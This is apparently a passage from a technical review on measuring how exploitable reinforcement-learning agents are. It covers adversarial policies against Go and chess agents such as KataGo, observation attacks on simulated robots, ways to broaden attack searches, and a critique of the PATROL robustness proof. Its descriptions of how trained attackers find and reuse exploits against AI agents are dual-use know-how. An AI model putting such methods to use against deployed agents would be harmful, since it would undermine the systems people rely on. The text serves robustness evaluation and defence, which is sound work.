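The main drawback of the learned attack is its running time. In Leduc poker, it took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as the exact calculation. The learned method is worthwhile only where the exact calculation is impossible, and a high score in a small game does not guarantee similar success in a large one.

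Timbers and colleagues tried the attack in two large games, against agents they had trained with AlphaZero, a self-play method that combines a network with tree search. Their Go agent won every game against two older Go programs without using search. The attacker learned to beat it at every level of search they tried, although the exploit took much longer to find with deeper search.

The exploit relied on end-of-game scoring, as did the pass-adversary that Wang and colleagues later trained against KataGo. The attacker waited until the board was almost full, then both sides passed, and the computer's scoring rules gave the attacker the win. The agent's network rated passing as unlikely, so the search hardly examined it until the very end. The network then predicted that passing would certainly win. Further search could lower that estimate, in one case to 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a win, but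 by then the search had examined passing so often that the agent chose it anyway.

The search found one exploit and kept using it. Nobody fixed that weakness and ran the attack again, so it is unknown whether the search could have found a second exploit, such as a cyclic attack.

In chess, the attack beat an early version of the agent, saved after 50,000 training updates, but not versions with 100,000 or more. Even the final network was not especially strong. Without search, it could not beat the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, and with search, it could not beat Stockfish above level 5. An ordinary chess program therefore probably did better against it than the trained attacker did. Timbers and colleagues believe the attacker had nothing to learn from because it never won an early game. They suggest first training the attacker's network to predict the results of the victim's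 self-play games. Researchers should also play existing strong programs against a victim that has survived an attack.

### Searching more widely

If each training run independently has a 30% chance of finding an exploit, three runs all fail in 34% of cases and 15 runs all fail in about 0.5%. More generally, with a chance $s$ per run, the number of runs needed to keep the probability of missing the exploit below $\delta$ is

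$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-s)}.$$

For $\delta = 5\%$, this gives nine runs if $s$ is 30%, 29 if it is 10% and 99 if it is 3%.

If runs differ only in their random seed, any other flaw affects all of them, so the calculation can be far too optimistic. Suppose only one in 20 combinations of settings suits a particular victim, and that a run with suitable settings succeeds 60% of the time. A researcher who picks one combination at random and runs it 15 times has about a 5% chance of finding the exploit. Trying a new random combination on each of the 15 runs takes the same total training, but gives a 3% chance per run and a 37% chance overall.

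Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, searched far more widely than most earlier work. They tested simulated robots against attacks on their observations. There is no opposing player in these experiments. The adversary changes the numbers that the robot receives about its surroundings, each by no more than a fixed amount, to make it act badly. They used three kinds of attack:

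| Attack | How it works | Attackers per agent |
|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | Learns which action would harm the robot most, then alters the observation to provoke it | 1,296 |
| SA-RL | Learns the altered observation directly | 600 |
| Robust SARSA | Trains a network to estimate how good each action is, and uses it to guide the changes | 432 |

Each agent faced 2,328 attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier studies. The PA-AD attackers came from 432 combinations of settings, each run with three random seeds.

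To test whether good settings carry over between defences, Andam and colleagues trained six defences and listed the strongest 5% of the 432 combinations of settings against each. They scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of combinations in both by the number in either, so two lists of 22 that share four combinations would score $4/40 = 0.1$. The scores were low, so settings that worked well against one defence were often poor against another.

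A likely reason is that each frozen victim presents a different learning problem. One defence may leave a weakness that a fast-learning attacker finds quickly, while another leaves one that takes slower learning or more exploration to find. Chance may also contribute, since a combination can reach the top 5% through one lucky run. Repeating the whole search against the same defence would show how much the lists vary by chance.

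The positive control is fairer when the baseline and hardened victims get the same tuning budget, even if the attack settings end up different. If the researcher tunes the settings on the baseline victim and reuses them on the hardened one, the hardened victim faces a poorly tuned attack.

The choice of attack can matter more than the number of attackers. One defended agent, which controlled a simulated two-legged walker, scored about 5,780 when it was not attacked. The best of 600 SA-RL attackers reduced its score to 4,701, and the best of 1,296 PA-AD attackers reduced it to 3,737. A smaller search using Robust SARSA found an attacker that reduced it to 1,624, more than twice the drop that either of the other attacks achieved.

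Andam and colleagues also found that average scores ranked the agents wrongly. In a comparison of five agents, both the mean and the median ranked one that failed catastrophically against some attackers above one with no such failures. In an invented example, agent X scores 4,000 against 420 attackers and 100 against the other 12, while agent Y scores 3,000 against all 432. X has the higher mean, 3,892 to 3,000, but an attacker who can choose the method will reduce X's score to 100.

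They recommend reporting the minimum or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers (conditional value at risk). Over the worst 5%, X averages about 1,870 and Y still scores 3,000. The minimum is the natural choice for exploitability, which is defined by the best possible opponent. The researcher still has to measure the strongest attacker again in new games.

Testing the six defences with a search of this size took about 8,300 processor-hours per environment, not counting the training of the defences. Andam and colleagues therefore tried smaller random searches with 7, 14, 28 or 56 combinations of settings for Robust SARSA. None found a stronger attack than the full search, but the larger ones came close, as we would expect from simple probability. A random sample of 14 combinations has a 51% chance of including at least one from the top 5%, and a sample of 56 has a 94% chance.

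They also used the full set of attackers to choose each defence's settings, so the published worst-case scores probably overstate robustness somewhat. Testing the defences against a new set of attackers would avoid this.

The dependence on settings probably carries over to adversarial policies, but the exact numbers do not, because an adversarial policy has to influence the victim through legal moves and may have to learn a long sequence of them before it has any effect. In Sumo Ants, Gleave and colleagues used settings tuned on two other games, a shortcut that is risky given these results.

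### Changing what the adversary tries to do

Different attacks on the same victim are less likely to share a flaw if they pursue different objectives. The original robot attack rewards the adversary only for winning. In 2021, Xian Wu and colleagues added a second objective, which rewards the adversary according to how far the victim's actions differ from those it would take if the adversary were not there. With this reward, an adversary that cannot yet win still learns which of its movements affect the victim.

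Guo and colleagues report that this action-deviation attack works better than the original one against ordinary victims in You Shall Not Pass and Pong. They then tried it on their hardened victims in all six games, and again the average adversary did not beat the victim's training partner. They also tried their own 2021 attack, designed for games that are not exactly zero-sum, in a version of You Shall Not Pass with rewards for intermediate progress. The PATROL victims again resisted better than self-play victims. Resisting attacks with three different objectives is better evidence of robustness than resisting one, though an adversary can change the victim's actions a great deal without making them worse.

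An exploration bonus addresses a different problem, that of an adversary that never tries the moves it needs. A simple version gives it the reward

$$r + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $N(s)$ is the number of times the adversary has visited state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. A state visited four times earns half the bonus of a state visited once. In large games almost no state occurs twice, so practical versions estimate novelty with a neural network instead of counting visits.

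The bonus gives the adversary a learning signal even while it loses every game, and the lack of one was the suspected problem in chess. But Go has vast numbers of novel positions with no strategic value, and an adversary may spend its training visiting them. Researchers should remove the bonus when they evaluate the adversary, because only the game's result counts towards exploitability.

### Borrowing adversaries from other victims

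Playing an existing adversary against another victim takes far less compute than training a new one, and can prove that an earlier search failed. In the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, $a_5$, $a_6$ and $a_8$ did poorly against their own victims at 16 or more visits, but $a_9$ beat all three victims even at 4,096 visits.

The earlier attacks had therefore missed a winning policy, and the training records suggest why:

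| Adversary | Training in its round (GPU-days) | Most visits its victim used in training |
|---|---|---|
| $a_5$ | 862 | 32 |
| $a_6$ | 304 | 16 |
| $a_7$ | 491 | 64 |
| $a_8$ | 308 | 16 |
| $a_9$ | 1,005 | 512 |

The attacks by $a_6$ and $a_8$ may have been too short. That explanation is less convincing for $a_5$, which trained for almost as long as $a_9$ but never advanced beyond a victim with 32 visits.

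It is less certain that the three victims were as easy to exploit as $v_9$. Tseng and colleagues think they probably were, because an adversary that could beat one victim could generally beat all the earlier ones, though they call this evidence suggestive. The adversary's win rate rose faster in the ninth round than in the fifth, sixth and eighth, so the earlier victims may have needed more training to exploit. But the researchers had improved the attack's settings early in the ninth round, and $a_9$ built on the training of every adversary before it. Attacking $v_5$ again, starting from $a_4$ and using the later settings and 1,005 GPU-days, would help distinguish these explanations.

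An adversary trained against a different victim can outperform one trained against the victim being tested. The adversary trained against KataGo's May 2024 network also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained against the December network won only 27%, despite almost four times as much additional training, so it was well short of a best response. Testing every available adversary against every victim, as in a cross-play matrix, would reveal such cases.

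Researchers can also train a new adversary starting from an old one. With this warm start, the attacker doesn't have to learn the game from scratch, but the choice of starting point affects which exploit the search finds. In the table below, a "late" start means an adversary that already used the cyclic attack successfully, and an "early" start means a checkpoint from before it had learned the attack.

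| New adversary | Start | Opponents during training | Wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the December 2023 network | Late | Many successive networks | 65% |
| $a_9$, including its earlier rounds | Late | Many successive networks | 59% |
| Attack on the May 2024 network | Late | Target network only | 75% |
| Stall-adversary | Late | Target network only | 5% |
| Atari-adversary | Early | Target network only | 4% |

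Tseng and colleagues suggest that a late start steers the search towards attacks that still work when the victim searches deeply. The stall-adversary does not fit this explanation, and five runs against three victims are too few to test it. But the attack that makes KataGo give up two stones came from an early start. A search that used only late starts might have produced more versions of the cyclic attack and missed this weakness, so it is sensible to try both.

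A curriculum of weaker victims helps when the adversary cannot win at all against the finished one, provided the steps between victims are small enough. In the attack that makes KataGo give up two stones, raising the victim from four visits to eight sharply lowered the adversary's win rate and almost stopped its progress, so the researchers added one visit at a time. They usually moved to the next level at a 75% win rate, but waited for 90% once the victim used about 512 visits, because games at the next level took much more compute.

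A weaker victim can be the target itself with less search, rather than an earlier version of it. Tseng and colleagues later concluded that the intermediate network in their fourth round had probably been unnecessary, and that starting with the finished network at four visits would have saved 420 GPU-days. If an adversary makes no progress on a curriculum with small steps, that is better evidence of robustness than failure against the full-strength victim alone, because the adversary had a chance to learn from wins along the way.

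### What a proof of robustness would add

All these checks improve the search, but a search can only raise the lower bound on exploitability. A claim that no adversary could do much better requires an upper bound. Guo and colleagues present PATROL as the first provable defence against adversarial policies. Its training works as follows:

1. Start with $K$ pairs of policies, one for each side of the game.
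2. For each policy, find the opponent in this group that does best against it.
3. Train the policy against that opponent with PPO, and repeat from the second step.
4. At the end, play the policies against each other and keep the strongest for each side.

Let $V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the first player's expected return. The theorem states that training converges to a pair $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ such that, for all policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

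$$V(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) - \varepsilon \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) + \varepsilon.$$

The right-hand inequality means that no opponent can push the first player's return more than $\varepsilon$ below what it earns against its partner. Together, the two inequalities limit each player's exploitability to $2\varepsilon$. The error $\varepsilon$ comes from estimating returns from a finite number of games, and halving it takes about four times as many games.

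The theorem assumes a two-player zero-sum game with simultaneous moves, bounded rewards, a smooth value function, suitable learning rates and a network large enough to represent the value function. Guo and colleagues say the result does not extend to turn-based games such as Go and poker. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any particular win rate.

The most demanding assumption concerns the size of the group. The proof follows the gap

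$$E = V(\pi_1^u, \pi_2) - V(\pi_1, \pi_2^v),$$

where $\pi_1^u$ and $\pi_2^v$ are the strongest opponents in the group for $\pi_2$ and $\pi_1$. When $E$ reaches zero, the proof concludes that the pair is in equilibrium. This is correct only if the group contains true best responses, which the proof assumes for a "reasonable large" $K$. Otherwise $E$ is another lower bound on the pair's combined exploitability, with the same limitation as any other search.

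In rock-paper-scissors, if every policy in the group plays rock, the strongest available opponent earns zero and $E = 0$, although an opponent who played paper would win every game. PPO would quickly find paper in this simple game, but in a robot contest the winning reply might be as hard to find as the exploits that self-play misses.

The experiments used two pairs ($K = 2$). Guo and colleagues found that three pairs gave similar results in You Shall Not Pass, but they tested the agents against a self-play opponent. The test therefore showed that a third pair added little ordinary skill, but it didn't establish that two pairs were enough to include a best response.

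Another step in the proof looks doubtful. The proof derives an inequality for two successive policies in training, then uses one for the current policy and the equilibrium, which may be far apart. The second inequality holds if the value function is concave (never curves upwards), but the theorem is meant to cover non-concave functions too.

The experimental results are more encouraging than the proof. PATROL reached the known equilibrium in all seven toy games tested, while ordinary self-play reached it for only two of the 14 players. PATROL took about 1.7 times as long to train as self-play in the two robot games with reported times. These results support PATROL as a practical defence, but they do not provide an upper bound for any of the trained robots.

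Robustness is easier to prove against attacks on observations. Andam and colleagues describe methods for calculating guaranteed limits on a network's outputs for every input within a small distance of the original. An adversarial policy has no such distance limit, because it can lead the victim into any position reachable by legal moves. Limits on a single output also do not directly limit the result of a whole game. For now, exact best responses in small games provide the clearest upper bounds on an adversary's success.

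### Combining the evidence

The table assumes that both victims faced equally well-tuned attacks. "Beaten" means that an adversary reliably scored above the baseline in new games, and the third column covers adversaries trained later or against other victims. KataGo's $v_5$ belongs in the third row, because its own adversary failed at 16 or more visits and $a_9$ later succeeded. The PATROL victims in You Shall Not Pass belong in the fourth row, and Sumo Ants in the last.

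| Baseline victim | Hardened victim | Later or borrowed adversaries | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaten | Beaten | Not needed | The hardened victim is vulnerable. The defence may still have reduced the adversary's gain or lengthened the crossing time. |
| Not beaten | Beaten | Not needed | The hardened victim is vulnerable, possibly because of the defence itself. The baseline victim may be robust, or the attack may not have suited it. |
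| Beaten | Not beaten | Beat the hardened victim | The hardened victim is vulnerable, and the first search failed. |
| Beaten | Not beaten | Also failed | The hardened victim resists these attacks at this budget. The case for robustness is stronger if the search was broad and found planted weaknesses. |
| Not beaten | Not beaten | Beat the hardened victim | The hardened victim is vulnerable, and the first attack was a poor test of both victims. |
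| Not beaten | Not beaten | Also failed or not tried | The experiment cannot distinguish robust victims from a weak attack. |
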